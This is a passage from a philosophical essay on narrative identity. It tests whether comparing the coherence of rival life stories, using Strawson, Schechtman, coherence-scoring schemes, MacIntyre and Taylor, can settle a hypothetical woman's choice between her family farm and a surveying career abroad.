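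The ethical thesis also has a version that does not depend on anyone's outlook. In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen argues that it is good for us when the parts of our lives connect like the parts of a good story. He is replying to Amy Berg, who argued against such views in 2023, and agrees with her that the best lives do not revolve around a single project. If he is right, Ana might have a reason to care about the shape of her life even though she never thinks about it, just as she has a reason to care about her blood pressure. This is the most promising way to give a story authority over someone who does not live by one. But it would need a further argument to pass the test of authority, because Ana has to be able to accept the reason as a reason, and Kauppinen would be asking an Episodic to value something she has never missed.

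### Whether Strawson attacked the right view

Schechtman replies that Strawson chose to attack the strongest version of her view. He quotes her most demanding sentence, in which she requires a person to conceive of his life as having the form and logic of a conventional, linear story, and he admits in a footnote that she also puts the view in weaker forms. He then observes that, on the strong form, he is not really a person. *Spectator to One's Own Life* describes this as a new kind of move in philosophy. Strawson set his own inner experience against a rival's theory, so anyone who defended the theory seemed to be calling a colleague's way of living deficient.

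Schechtman's later distinction between a person-narrative and a self-narrative removes the insult. A person-narrative requires only that people recognise that they continue over time and are answerable for what they did, and Strawson recognises both. But anything he and Schechtman can agree on is too weak to help Ana choose. She knows that at 60 she will be just as answerable for having signed the papers at 40 as for having refused.

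Hyvärinen (2012), in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, objects to Strawson's idea of a story, which is modelled on a conventional story told in words, with some unity of development. Hyvärinen contrasts this with the work of narrative scholars. Monika Fludernik holds that a narrative needs someone who experiences something but does not need a plot, and that strictly chronological reports are the least narrative kind. According to David Herman and the psychologist Jerome Bruner, people tell stories mainly when something disrupts the course of events they expected. By these standards, Virginia Woolf and Marcel Proust, whom Strawson lists as Episodics, wrote narrative at its purest. Hyvärinen also finds it odd that Strawson's list of Diachronics includes Plato, Augustine and Heidegger but no novelists.

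Strawson could accept much of this, since he calls the novelist Iris Murdoch both strongly Episodic and a natural story-teller. But he denies that she must therefore have seen her own life as a story. Hyvärinen makes the same distinction when he says he could give an interviewer a narrative of his life without experiencing his life as a narrative or thinking that he has one. He agrees that people differ in how they turn their memories into stories, and he recognises himself in the description of an Episodic.

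Hyvärinen's broader idea of narrative is more realistic than Strawson's, but it does not make the method work. Ana may make sense of her life through dozens of small stories, each about a day when something went wrong, and tell them differently to different people. Hyvärinen suggests that telling one episode well can bring back possibilities that a smooth life story leaves out, such as what would have happened if she had caught the train in spring as planned. That could be good for her, but she would then have no single story of her life to compare with another for coherence.

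### How much introspection proves

Several of Strawson's critics object to his evidence. Battersby (2006), in *Narrativity, Self, and Self-Representation*, admires the attack on the standard view but finds that Strawson often answers a claim by asserting the opposite instead of arguing for it, and leaves his main terms imprecise. Battersby thinks that people experience themselves as both Diachronic and Episodic. Hyvärinen asks whether an episode lasts ten minutes or ten years, and Strawson's definitions, which mention only the "further" past, do not settle it. The length matters for Ana because if her present self goes back seven years, it includes the farm and leaves out the city, so an Episodic Ana might feel closer to the loyal daughter simply because that part of her life is more recent.

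Arca uses Ricoeur's doubts about introspection against Strawson, asking why so many people look inward and find that their selves last if introspection reveals that selves are short-lived. The objection counts against Strawson's metaphysical claim that his present self was not there in the past. It counts for less against his claim about how life seems to him, because two people who report different experiences of their pasts may both be accurate, whereas two people who disagree about what a self is can't both be right. Strawson needs only the claim about experience to deny the psychological thesis. Arca thinks Ricoeur would also reject that thesis, since on Ricoeur's view nobody experiences life as a story from the start.

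Arca also reads Strawson as holding that Diachronics are mistaken and ought to become Episodic. But in *Against Narrativity*, Strawson says that both are good ways to live, that each side tends to misjudge the other, and that Episodics who look down on Diachronics are as wrong as Diachronics who pity Episodics.

According to Lukić (2024), in *Can Narratoscepticism Be a Valid Alternative?*, Strawson's evidence consists of his own case and those of some dead writers. Lukić thinks true Episodics must be very few and suggests two ways someone could become one. Trauma may make the past painful to revisit and leave the future empty of possibilities. A consumer society may also teach people to live for the present, although Lukić thinks anyone who really held such an ideology would be living by a narrative. He compares Episodics with psychopaths, who make up less than one per cent of people by the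 estimate he cites, and argues that we do not redesign ethics to suit psychopaths.

The figure is for psychopaths, and neither Lukić nor Strawson has a count of Episodics. The comparison is also unfair. Ethical theories can set psychopaths aside because they lack the moral understanding the theories require, but nobody has shown that Episodics lack it. Lukić argues that they do. He says a person must see herself as an actor in her society's shared story to act intelligibly in it, so a natural Episodic would have to become Narrative to meet other people's demands. But Westlund's newly married man met such a demand, and understood that he ought to call his wife, without thinking about his past or future.

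Lukić concludes that Strawson has at most limited the psychological thesis. Even a limit matters to anyone choosing a method. If one person in a thousand were Episodic, a theory of the typical self might ignore her, but a counsellor who had her as a client could not. Mackenzie and Poltera go further and say that the case of Elyn Saks, who has written about her own schizophrenia, shows what truly episodic experience is like. Her experience had broken down in a way that Strawson's has not, since he can plan, remembers his life, and knows whose life it is.

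Strawson's testimony about himself is decent evidence that at least one person does not see his life as a story. One such person would be enough to refute the claim that everyone does. His testimony cannot show how many people are like him, and readers who recognise themselves in his essay are not a representative sample. He also cannot rule out by introspection that he has a story he isn't aware of. He imagines a critic who insists that he does have one, and he calls the result a stand-off. That seems right unless the critic can name something that such a story would explain and Strawson's habits and memories would not.

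### Evidence beyond introspection

Cases of severe memory loss bear on a slightly different question, whether a person's values depend on being able to relive the past. A well-known case is K.C., a Canadian man who, after a motorcycle accident, could not recollect any event from his own life or picture events in his future, though he kept much of his general knowledge. If someone in his condition still cares about what he cared about before, his values do not depend on being able to relive his past.

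Even so, K.C. was not an Episodic in Strawson's sense. Strawson remembers the incident with the boat but does not feel that it happened to his present self, whereas K.C. had no such memories. Someone who remembers none of her life may also still know its outline, as we know the outline of a stranger's, and could in principle make it into a story.

Some healthy people have never been able to relive events from their own pasts, a condition that psychologists call severely deficient autobiographical memory. They are closer to Strawson's case because no injury has changed them. They can hold jobs and lead ordinary lives, which counts against the view that people need such memories to function. But they too may know the outline of their lives, so their lack of vivid memories does not show that they lack a story.

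Questionnaires come closer to what a counsellor wants to know. Hallford and Mellor's Awareness of Narrative Identity Questionnaire asks people how aware they are of having stories about their lives, and how well their memories seem to them to connect by time, cause and theme. A low score would be a good reason to doubt that a story could settle Ana's conflict, but a high score would be weaker evidence that one could, because people can see connections in their lives without thinking they ought to act on them.

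### What a story can do for those who do not tell one

Leuenberger, in *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self*, offers a way to accept Strawson's report without giving up on narrative. She builds on the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's view that a self is a cluster of interacting features. His ten features include the body, emotions, habits, relationships with others, and the abilities to reflect and to narrate. No single feature is essential, so someone who loses the ability to narrate, or never had it, is still a self.

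Leuenberger thinks narrative has a special role for people who do narrate, because it organises the other features. Someone who explains that her violent outbursts came from a tumour and were not really hers is deciding which of her emotions and acts belong to her. A story can also link a single act to a long-term aim and give an event its personal meaning. Winning a marathon, for example, means something different to a woman who has trained for years than to someone who entered on a whim. If Ana is a narrator, her story already affects what each of her ideals means to her, so asking which ideal fits it best is a question in her own terms.

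Leuenberger says that for people who do not narrate, the other features can support their sense of who they are, and stories that others tell about them can partly fill the gap. The second suggestion needs care in Ana's case, because her mother has a story about her and also a farm to pass on. Leuenberger also says that the person's own narrative is what matters for self-definition, because it guides what she does. In her example, a man whose mother sees him as a talented artist will not look for a gallery as long as he doesn't see himself as one. So a mother's story may help a stranger understand Ana, but it cannot by itself give Ana a reason to stay.

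Leuenberger disagrees with Strawson about responsibility. She thinks that planning a life and answering for past acts make sense only for someone who represents herself as lasting through time, and she ties binding commitments to narrators whose stories meet Schechtman's constraints. But Episodics can be bound by contracts. Otherwise a notary should refuse Ana's signature, which is absurd. To sign, a person only needs to know that the human being who signs will have to honour the deed, and Episodics know that.

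### Judging Ana's case

How well Ana tells her life story is not a good guide to whether she lives by one. If asked for the story of her life, she will probably tell it, because people know how to answer that request. Hyvärinen notes that in life-story interviews some people give a linear overview with causes and effects, while others dwell on a few dense episodes and don't always connect them. That difference is worth noticing, but it concerns how people talk rather than whether they live by a story.

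A better test is to look at Ana's past decisions that had nothing to do with the farm. Suppose she once turned down a course in accounting. If she says it did not fit with where her life was going, fit has mattered to her before. If she says the course was on Thursdays and she doesn't like sums, fit probably hasn't mattered. One such answer proves little, but several in the same direction would be good evidence, and the rival ideals would not have influenced them much. The judge could also tell her a coherent story about one of these decisions and ask whether it makes her surer that she decided well. Some people find such a story illuminating, while others agree that it is true but do not see why it should matter.

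If Ana says that the girl who left at 19 was someone else, the judge should ask what else she disowns. Hyvärinen was a dogmatic Marxist-Leninist in the 1970s and now hardly recognises that young man. He suggests that people often say "that wasn't really me" to distance themselves from an earlier life or to gain acceptance in a new one. A woman he interviewed described her years as an activist as a time in borrowed clothes. She disowned those years but still saw herself as the same person throughout. If Ana is Episodic by temperament, she should feel distant from most of her remote past, including the parts that give her reasons to stay. If she feels distant only from the surveyor, she is probably siding with the loyal daughter already, and her apparent temperament is part of the conflict.

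The judge should also consider whether trauma has changed Ana's outlook. Lukić's suggestion about trauma is plausible for some people, and Ana still tenses when the phone rings late at night. If she stopped thinking about the past and the future when her father was injured, her present outlook may not be her usual one. It makes sense to ask people who knew her before the injury, and to ask Ana again in a few months, since Strawson expects a person's outlook to vary with her health and what she is doing.

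If Ana does turn out to be Episodic and uninterested in form, the story has no authority over her, at least on the standard that she must be able to accept its reasons as reasons. A counsellor could still try to teach her to see her life as a story, and Strawson allows that people can cultivate this outlook. But Ana would then accept the result because the counsellor had trained her to, and the counsellor would need a separate reason to think the training was good for her. Strawson thinks such training often does harm by persuading people that they lack something they never needed.

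An Episodic Ana would still have reasons from her past. If she owes her old firm money, she owes it even if she doesn't feel that she is the person who borrowed it, and what she has learned about farming in seven years is still true. But she could not argue that one choice would make her life a better whole. Strawson says that, so far as he cares about himself, he cares about how he is now. That would not settle her conflict either, because she wants to be both the loyal daughter and the independent person now.

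Suppose, though, that Ana does live by a story. She feels that she was the one who stood on the platform, she has turned down jobs because they didn't lead where she was going, and it bothers her that she can't say what the last seven years were for. Because she looks for form in her life and has acted on what she found, she can accept a story's coherence as a reason, so it is worth asking which of her two stories is more coherent.

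## Comparing rival life stories for coherence

Ana can only compare her stories if she writes them down, because a vague feeling that one course "fits" is hard to check. She can write at least three.

In the *homecoming*, Ana grows up on the farm and leaves at 19 to find out what she can do without her parents. She becomes a good surveyor in the city. When she is 33, her father injures his back. She goes home for a season and finds that farming matters more to her than surveying did. She always meant to come back one day. At 40 she signs the papers and runs the farm as someone who has tried another life and prefers this one.

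In the *emancipation*, she leaves at 19 because she wants a life that nobody has arranged for her, and for fourteen years she has one. Then her father's injury interrupts it, and her parents keep her on the farm for seven years. The offer from her old firm makes her see how much she has given up. She takes the post abroad, and this time she tells her parents she will not come back to farm.

In the *divided life*, she has belonged to both places since she was 19. In the city she rang home every Sunday to ask about the animals, and on the farm she has kept her field notebooks and still reads the firm's newsletter. When she follows one ideal, she misses the other. At 40 she does not know whether to sign the deed or the contract.

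### Correcting the drafts

Two sentences in these drafts breach the reality constraint. Ana did not always mean to come back, since she told the firm she would return by spring and believed it. She can repair the homecoming story by saying she expected to leave again and was surprised to find she wanted to stay. The emancipation story is wrong to say that her parents "keep" her on the farm. Suppose they offered in the second year to hire a man for the heavy work, and she told them not to bother. She may still feel that they expected her to stay, and Schechtman would allow her that reading. But she has to admit that she stayed of her own accord, at first because her father could not lift and later because she couldn't bring herself to tell him she was going.

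The articulation constraint is easier to meet. Ana can explain why she left, why she came home and why she turned down the hired man. In the divided life, she appeals sometimes to loyalty and sometimes to independence, but the constraint does not require a single reason for all her choices. Once the two sentences are corrected, all three stories meet the constraint.

### Scoring the stories

Psychologists have developed ways to score how coherent a story is. In *Coherence of Personal Narratives across the Lifespan*, Reese, Haden and colleagues (2011) call a personal narrative coherent if it makes sense to a listener who knows nothing about the event. The listener should be able to tell when and where the event happened, what happened, and what it meant to the narrator. Coherence in this sense has little to do with artistic quality, and a perfectly coherent story can be dull.

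Coders using their scheme score a story from 0 to 3 on each of three dimensions. For *context*, a story gets 0 if the narrator mentions neither time nor place, 1 if she mentions only one, 2 if she mentions both, and 3 if both are specific. *Chronology* depends on how many of the actions a listener could place on a timeline. A story gets 1 for fewer than half, 2 for between half and three quarters, and 3 for more than three quarters. The narrator may jump back and forth in time as long as she makes the order clear.

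*Theme* is about the point of the story. A narrative gets 0 if it wanders too far for anyone to identify its topic, 1 if the topic is clear but barely developed, and 2 if the narrator develops it by explaining causes and interpreting what happened. To get 3, she must also reach a resolution that adds something new, such as a link to other experiences, to her future or to her idea of herself. The resolution need not be happy, but it doesn't raise the score unless the topic is developed. Reese and colleagues imagine a child who says that she ate ice cream and fell down, and that this is why she shouldn't run on the sidewalk. She gets only 1 because she draws a lesson but barely develops the story behind it.

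The scores below apply these criteria to Ana's corrected drafts. They are only illustrative, because the stories are invented and no trained coder has rated them.

| Dimension | What earns 3 points | Homecoming | Emancipation | Divided life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A specific time and a specific place | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chronology | A listener can order more than three quarters of the actions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
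| Theme | A developed topic with a resolution that adds something new | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The homecoming and the emancipation score the same on every dimension. They share their dates and places, and each ends with Ana learning something about herself. The divided life scores lower on theme because it stops at the kitchen table without a resolution. But Ana could raise its score by adding one sentence, such as "I am someone who will miss a place wherever I live." That would link the story to her idea of herself, but it would not help her decide which document to sign. Van Gils makes the same objection to Schechtman and Thomas Schramme, who suggest that a person can integrate a conflict into her life story. He thinks this lets her accept the conflict but doesn't help her decide what to do.

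Ana is also using the scheme for something it wasn't made for, since Reese and colleagues designed it for narratives of single events and deliberately set aside stories of a whole life. The nearest published use to hers may be *Narrative Coherence of Turning Point Memories*, in which researchers used the scheme to code accounts by 333 Belgians aged 18 to 30, each about one experience that had changed their life or the kind of person they were. Ana could properly score her account of the day she came home, but the score wouldn't help her choose between two futures.

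### Whether better scoring would break the tie

The stories may tie because the scheme is crude. Adults don't have much room to differ on it. In the adult samples that Reese and colleagues coded, the average was above 2.5 for chronology and above 2 for theme. Someone who has thought about her life for seven years, and has a friend to point out the gaps, will probably score near the top with any story she takes seriously.

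If one of Ana's stories did score higher, the reason might be that she has had more practice telling it. When 44 college women wrote about intensely negative events twice, two years apart, those who scored high on context the first time tended to do so again, but the same was not true of chronology or theme. Reese and colleagues suggest that how coherently an adult tells a story may depend less on a general skill than on how much she has reflected on the particular event. Ana has spent seven years explaining to the neighbours why she is back, so the story of her homecoming may come out more smoothly.

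Stories about the same subject can also score well or badly. For the experiment in *Be coherent and become heard*, researchers wrote eight versions of a story on each of 16 topics, including falling in love, failing exams and a mother's cancer, and used the same scheme to vary their coherence systematically. This was possible because the score depends on how someone tells a story, so Ana can raise the score of her emancipation story by telling it more coherently.

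Some coherence scales are made for whole life stories. In *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*, Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas (2018) asked 96 students in Turkey and Germany to narrate their lives in about 15 minutes. Raters scored each narrative from 1 to 7 on three kinds of coherence. Temporal coherence is whether a listener can tell when things happened, thematic coherence is how well common themes connect the different parts, and causal-motivational coherence is how well the narrator explains how she became who she is.

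The last of these probably would not distinguish between Ana's two stories either, though it looks promising. A narrator can score well by explaining how she changed, and Ana could do that in both. In the homecoming story, she could explain how the city made her ready to farm, and in the emancipation story, how the farm taught her what she could not live without.

Even if the emancipation story did win, there is a reason to distrust these scales. The students in Turkey told less coherent life narratives than those in Germany, and Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas conclude that the life story is better suited to expressing an individual identity than one that depends on relationships with others. A loyal daughter may explain herself by whose daughter she is, which gives her less development to narrate than an independent person who explains herself by how she developed. The scales might therefore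 be biased towards independence. This is only a suspicion, because the study compared different narrators, not two stories by the same one. The students' parents also differed in education, from an average of about seven years in the provincial Turkish group to more than thirteen in the native German group.

### Why unity does not choose

The two stories would tie even on a perfect scale, because Ana is like Juliet in van Gils's example, who could unify her identities by putting either one first. A life story ranks ideals by the roles it gives them. In the homecoming story, loyalty sets the direction and the years in the city prepare Ana for the farm. In the emancipation story, independence sets the direction and the years on the farm are an interruption. Ana can swap these roles without omitting an event or leaving a step unexplained. What she did for the lower-ranked ideal still makes sense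 as preparation, duty, temptation or mistake, because nearly anything fits one of these labels.

Not every pair of stories ties. The homecoming would easily be the more coherent story if Ana had only ever imagined a life of independence. Ties arise when someone has lived by both ideals for long enough to have acted on each. Such people are also the most likely to need help, since someone whose past lies almost entirely on one side is less likely to be torn.

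Velleman's account of how people continue their stories has the same difficulty. According to van Gils's report of it, a person can continue her story in several ways, none of which is required for the story to be true. Velleman says she should choose by asking how best to continue it. But if "best" means most coherent, the question has two answers for Ana, and if it means something else, she is choosing on some basis other than coherence.

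### The ending that Ana has to supply

Rival life stories can easily be equally coherent because events take much of their meaning from what comes later. Altshuler points out in *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality* that whether a story is one of triumph or failure depends on how it turns out. He gives the example of Horace Pippin, who took up painting to strengthen an arm wounded in the First World War. Pippin turned out to have great talent, so the wound now looks like the start of his career as a painter, though it did not look that way in the trenches.

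The phone call about her father's back is Ana's equivalent of the wound. If she takes over the farm, the call will have brought her home, but if she goes abroad, it will have made her lose seven years. Its meaning depends on her choice, so she can't use that meaning to decide what to do.

Altshuler thinks this applies even to a person's motives. People usually act from a mixture of feelings and circumstances, and a narrative picks out the ones that count as the reason. Which ones it makes sense to pick depends partly on what the person does later. Ana may have turned down the hired man both because she liked the work and because she was afraid of seeming to push her father aside. If she stays, liking the work will look like her real motive, and if she leaves, the fear will. A diary from that year would limit this, because it would show what she thought at the time, whatever she decided later.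 But it might well record both feelings.

Camp compares someone in the middle of her life with a reader in the middle of a novel. Neither knows the ending, but the reader trusts that the author has planned one and that the details will matter. Some people trust God or fate in the same way. Without such trust, Ana can only guess at an ending. Camp warns that the guess can do harm, because an assumed story makes one path stand out by hiding the others. If Ana already sees herself as the prodigal child, signing the deed may feel like the only possible next step, and if she signs, she will make the story come true.

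Ana could try to avoid guessing by asking how well her past leads up to each ending, as she did when she drafted the homecoming and the emancipation. But how she interprets her past depends on which ending she assumes. If she assumes she will sign, the city years become preparation, and if she assumes she will leave, the farm years become a detour. Because she interprets her past to match each ending, neither can fit much better than the other.

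Camp suggests that people also understand themselves in ways that don't depend on an ending, for example through labels and metaphors. A woman can be a mother or a philosophy professor now, whatever happens later. Ana therefore doesn't have to guess how her story will end, but "daughter" and "surveyor" are both true of her today, and her conflict is between those two labels.

### How strictly a choice must fit the past

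Someone who still wants coherence to decide might say that Ana counts stories as coherent too easily, and that a choice is coherent only if it closely fits the life she has actually led. Van Gils reconstructs the reasoning behind this view. People are aware of having a past and a future, they want to make sense to themselves, and narrative is the best way to do so. Defenders of the view infer that a person should choose whatever makes most sense given her story so far, and that a choice is less rational the worse it fits. Van Gils thinks this inference is unjustified. He draws much of the reasoning from Velleman, but notes that Velleman himself allows a person to do the less intelligible thing for the sake of an ideal.

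A strict standard of fit favours going on as before, and van Gils argues that it therefore makes radical change look irrational when it isn't. One of his examples is a doctoral student who works twelve-hour days in the laboratory and takes medicine for a permanent cold to keep going. One day she asks herself what she is doing. Ambition has driven her all her life, so an administrative job at the university would fit her story badly, but she has come to doubt that ambition. Goldie makes a similar point about people in a midlife crisis, who can't use their life story to weigh their options because they have lost confidence in the values that shaped it.

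Van Gils also describes a woman who has always been afraid to leave her village, falls in love on holiday and moves abroad. Her love makes sense of the move, though nothing in her story so far would. He concludes that fit with one's past is only one way of making sense to oneself. Other ways he gives are moral concern and other people's needs, as when a teacher at a private school gives up a comfortable life to adopt an orphan.

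Strict fit does not even give Ana a clear answer. She has spent 26 years on the farm, counting her childhood, and 14 in the city, so the farm fits better if every year counts. If only the years since she left home at 19 count, the city fits better, by 14 years to seven. If the most recent years matter most, the farm fits better again, but then her future would depend on years she never planned, merely because they had gone on for so long. She would need a reason to prefer one way of counting, and coherence doesn't provide one.

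The natural response is to loosen the standard. A defender of narrative can say that the woman who leaves her village has a perfectly good story, in which love finally made her brave. People often tell such stories, and Habermas and Reese (2015), in *Getting a life takes time*, describe bridging a change as one purpose of a life story. Someone whose circumstances or character change can keep a sense of who she is by explaining how the change came about. Van Gils himself accepts that the narrative view leaves room for ordinary changes of direction.

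But if stories of conversion count as coherent, it is hard to see which stories would not. Ana could sign the deed, take the post, or enter a convent, and her story would be coherent as long as she could explain afterwards what had changed her mind. She could use the standard to justify whatever she did, so it would not help her decide what to do.

The best hope is a standard between these two, which might admit a change only if something earlier in the life had prepared for it. Mackenzie's checks on imagined futures work roughly like this, since one of them is whether the future fits the identities a person already has. Such a standard could exclude the convent if Ana had never shown any interest in religion. It might also exclude conversions that come too often, because, as Goldie says, nobody can exchange her deepest values as casually as a mobile phone. But it would admit both the homecoming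 and the emancipation, because Ana has prepared for each of them for years. So an intermediate standard can be a reasonable test of far-fetched options and still not settle a conflict between two ideals that a person has lived by.

### What the comparison is still good for

Drafting the stories hasn't settled Ana's choice, but it has ruled out two bad reasons. If she had signed because she had always meant to come back, or left because her parents had kept her there, she would have acted on a false account of her past. Either choice may still be right, but she now has to make it for reasons that don't depend on that account. If she found that staying appealed to her only in the false version, that would count heavily against staying.

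Comparing life stories can also reveal problems that a tidy story hides. Altshuler describes what he calls the Fragmentation Objection to the idea that a narrative makes up a person's identity. A unified narrative has to leave out whatever doesn't fit, but the omitted parts of the person go on affecting what she does. He cites Velleman's criticism of Frankfurt, who thought that people could unify their wills by identifying with some desires and treating the others as foreign. Velleman replied that the rejected desires keep affecting a person and that she is then less able to control them.

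Altshuler uses the objection against a theory of identity, but Ana can use it as a practical check. After writing each story, she can list the things she did that she had to leave out or explain away. For the homecoming story, the list might include the notebooks, the newsletter and the fact that she has never told the firm she isn't coming back. These suggest that she would still want a life of her own after she signed. That wish might come out as resentment, or as quarrels with her father over small things like a fence.

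The list for the emancipation story might begin with the hired man, since a woman who only wanted to get away would have accepted the offer. It might also include that she still looks for sagging gates when she visits other people's farms. If she went abroad, that part of her might make her feel guilty every harvest, or fly home whenever her mother sounded tired.

She could try to write a story that leaves nothing out, but Altshuler thinks a narrative that includes everything loses its unity. The story of the divided life comes closest to including everything, and it is the one that ended without a resolution.

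Ana learns more about her options from the two lists than she did from the scores. She still can't tell from them which drawbacks are worse, because resentment over breakfast and guilt at harvest are not failures of coherence that she could count and compare. She would think the guilt worse if she judged as a loyal daughter, and the resentment worse if she judged as an independent person.

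## Choosing between equally coherent stories

Someone who believes in life stories need not accept that Ana's homecoming and emancipation stories are tied. Ana asked how well each story hangs together. She could instead ask whether either story lets her explain why the other attracted her. MacIntyre and Taylor both defend tests of this kind, and theirs is the best case that a narrative can settle a choice between ideals.

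### MacIntyre's quest

MacIntyre thinks the story of a life should be true as well as coherent. In a passage of *After Virtue* that *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (2020) reproduces, he considers three accounts of Thomas Becket, the archbishop murdered in Canterbury in 1170. One presents him as a saint, another presents him as the hero of a saga, and the third, by a modern Cambridge historian, presents his life as a tragedy. MacIntyre sides with the historian. He wants an account that is "both true and intelligible", so one story can be better than another even if a reader can follow both.

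For MacIntyre, a life also has a direction. Ratajczyk (2018), in *The Moral Person in a Narrative Frame*, quotes his claim that to ask what is good for me is to ask how I can best live out the unity of my life and complete it. He understands that unity as a quest for the good, in which the seeker does not know at the start exactly what she is looking for and finds out by pursuing it. In a passage quoted by Lippitt in *Getting the story straight* (2007), he contrasts her with miners searching for gold, who know what gold is.

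Ana may already have learned something this way. At 19 she thought being independent meant answering to nobody. In the city she answered to clients and a boss and didn't mind, because she had chosen them, and she came to think that choosing was what she had wanted all along.

But the idea of a quest doesn't settle where Ana should go next, since she could go on seeking on the farm or abroad. MacIntyre concludes that the good life is the life spent seeking the good life, and even Anthony Rudd, a philosopher sympathetic to him, calls this "disappointingly empty". The assumption that a person can come to understand her own aim better, and not just change it, is useful to Ana, but she needs a way to tell the two apart.

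### How a crisis ends

MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (reprinted in 2006) begins with ordinary people who find that they have badly misread their situation. A man thinks his employers value him, and they suddenly fire him. Someone falls out of love and can't see how she was so wrong about the other person. Evidence that had seemed to point one way turns out to support rival interpretations, as Ana's seven years on the farm do.

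MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. He says it ends when the person constructs a new narrative that explains both how she could reasonably have held her old beliefs and how they could have misled her so badly. The old story becomes part of this larger one. In the 1977 essay he applies the same standard to science, where a successful theory shows both why people must reject or modify earlier theories and why those theories were credible before it appeared.

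Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, traces how MacIntyre later turned this into three requirements. Someone in a crisis must solve the problem that caused it, explain what left the old view open to that failure, and fit both into the larger story of her life or her tradition. The second is the most demanding. If Ana woke up tomorrow certain that she should leave but couldn't say what had made her want to stay, she would have no reason to trust the new certainty more than the old feeling. If she can say it, changing her ideal need not be arbitrary. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) argues similarly about religion that when a tradition in crisis finds its solution in another tradition, someone who converts to the other is moving towards greater intelligibility, not choosing irrationally.

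Even a successful resolution gives no certainty. MacIntyre compares Shakespeare's Hamlet with Jane Austen's Emma. When Emma discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position, she adopts Mr Knightley's view as simply the truth, whereas Hamlet has learned that his next interpretation may fail too. MacIntyre thinks Hamlet is the better model, because the most anyone can claim is to have the best account so far.

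### Reasoning in transitions

MacIntyre doubts that there is a neutral judge between the two stories. In another essay, which Corfield (2006) discusses in *More about MacIntyre*, he imagines someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs both to the native Irish and to the English settlers. The Irish call a certain place Doire Colmcille, after St Columba's oak grove, and the English call it Londonderry. What the English see as the first acquisition of unowned land, the Irish see as the seizure of something that can never be private property. Speakers of a modern language can express both views, but MacIntyre thinks they share too few assumptions to settle the dispute. Corfield draws a parallel with set theory, in which mathematicians can restate any proof without being able to say whether the theorem was worth proving. Coherence scales have the same weakness, since raters can apply them to every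 life story only because the scoring doesn't depend on any view of what a life is for.

Taylor, who cites MacIntyre's essay, starts instead from what a person already accepts. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* he complains that philosophers have shaped their idea of practical reasoning to answer a sceptic who accepts nothing. He prefers to argue from the other person's own premises, which he calls *ad hominem* argument. On this view, her mistake comes from "confusion, unclarity, or an unwillingness to face" something that she can't honestly reject. People often show what they accept by making what Taylor calls special pleas. For example, a man who cheats his business partner will usually say that this partner deserved it, which concedes that cheating is generally wrong.

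In *Sources of the Self*, Taylor calls this kind of argument "reasoning in transitions". Its steps are as follows, with MacIntyre's demand added as the fourth.

1. Take a person who holds one view, A, and list what she accepts while she holds it.
2. Describe how she might move from A to another view, B.
3. Name an error in A that the move would correct, in terms she could accept while she still holds A.
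4. Explain, from B, why A seemed right to her.
5. Describe the opposite move, from B to A, and look just as hard for an error that it would correct.
6. If only the move to B corrects an error, conclude that B is better than A. This doesn't show that B is better than every other view.

Several kinds of change count as gains. One is removing a contradiction. Ana may believe that a loyal daughter is honest with her parents and yet, out of loyalty, falsely tell them that she never thinks about her old firm. Another is clearing up a confusion, such as assuming that she can only be independent far from home. Others are admitting the importance of something she had ignored, such as her skill at surveying, and recognising a motive she had not acknowledged, such as fear of her father's disappointment. Feeling better afterwards does not count, because people can feel better after giving up things they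 should have kept.

### Testing Ana's two moves

On the facts so far, Ana can make either move look like a correction. If she adopts the emancipation story, she can say that the pull of home was guilt. If she adopts the homecoming story, she can say that the pull to leave was a young woman's need to prove herself. Neither explanation has much evidence behind it yet, so she looks for more. Here are two versions of what she might find.

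| What Ana looks into | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Her Sunday calls from the city | Her mother remembers that Ana asked about the animals only when her father didn't come to the phone | She asked about the animals whoever answered |
| Her diary from the year she turned down the hired man | It is all about how her father would take it | It is about her father and about how much she likes the work |
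| Six weeks last summer, when she stayed with a friend and a cousin ran the farm | She rang to ask how her father was, and never asked about the farm | She rang about both, and came home early to see the hay in |
| The field notebooks | She opens them all year round | She opens them all year round |

In the first version, Ana's longing for home grows when she doesn't know how her father is and fades when she knows he is well. She has mistaken worry about him for a wish to farm, which was easy to do because she has never known him and the farm apart. So she can explain both what was wrong with the homecoming story and why it convinced her.

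Adopting the homecoming story instead does much worse, because Ana then has to explain away the pull to leave. If she only needed to prove herself, she had done so by 33, after fourteen years of work, yet she still opens the notebooks. If she says she opens them when she is tired of mud, she has to explain why she also opens them in June. She can find an excuse each time, but her only reason to believe it is that it preserves the homecoming story. On these facts the test favours the emancipation story.

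Her parents' disappointment still matters, and they still want her to have the farm. But Ana had pictured a loyal daughter as someone who takes over the farm gladly, and had taken her longing for home as proof that she was that daughter. Now she can ask what loyalty to her father requires, which may be less than taking over the farm. She can also accept the reason for leaving while still thinking as a loyal daughter, so the conclusion has authority for her. The same test would have favoured the farm if she had opened the notebooks only after quarrels with her father and forgotten them whenever the two made up.

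In the second version, both pulls persist. Ana wants to be on the farm even when her father is well, and she wants to survey even when nothing is wrong at home. She could still call the first pull guilt or the second restlessness, but only because she needs to explain it away. Neither label would correct an error, so the test can't settle the choice between the homecoming and the emancipation.

If she moves from either of these stories to the divided life, she admits the importance of something she had played down. By Taylor's standard that is a gain, so the divided life is, perhaps unexpectedly for her, the best of the three accounts of her, though it scored lowest for coherence. Unfortunately, it is also the only one that doesn't tell her which document to sign.

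Many people would probably fall between the two versions. Ana might find that worry explains some of her longing for home but not all of it. She would then understand her conflict more accurately but would still have it.

### Whether the story does any of the work

One could object that in the first version Ana's values settled the matter and the story contributed nothing. Lippitt makes a similar point against Rudd in a dispute about Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* (1843). In that book a rootless young man called A receives long letters from Judge William, who urges him to marry, work and commit himself. Rudd thinks the judge's argument is essentially MacIntyre's. On this reading, A has a reason to change because his life lacks a narrative structure and people want their lives to be coherent narratives.

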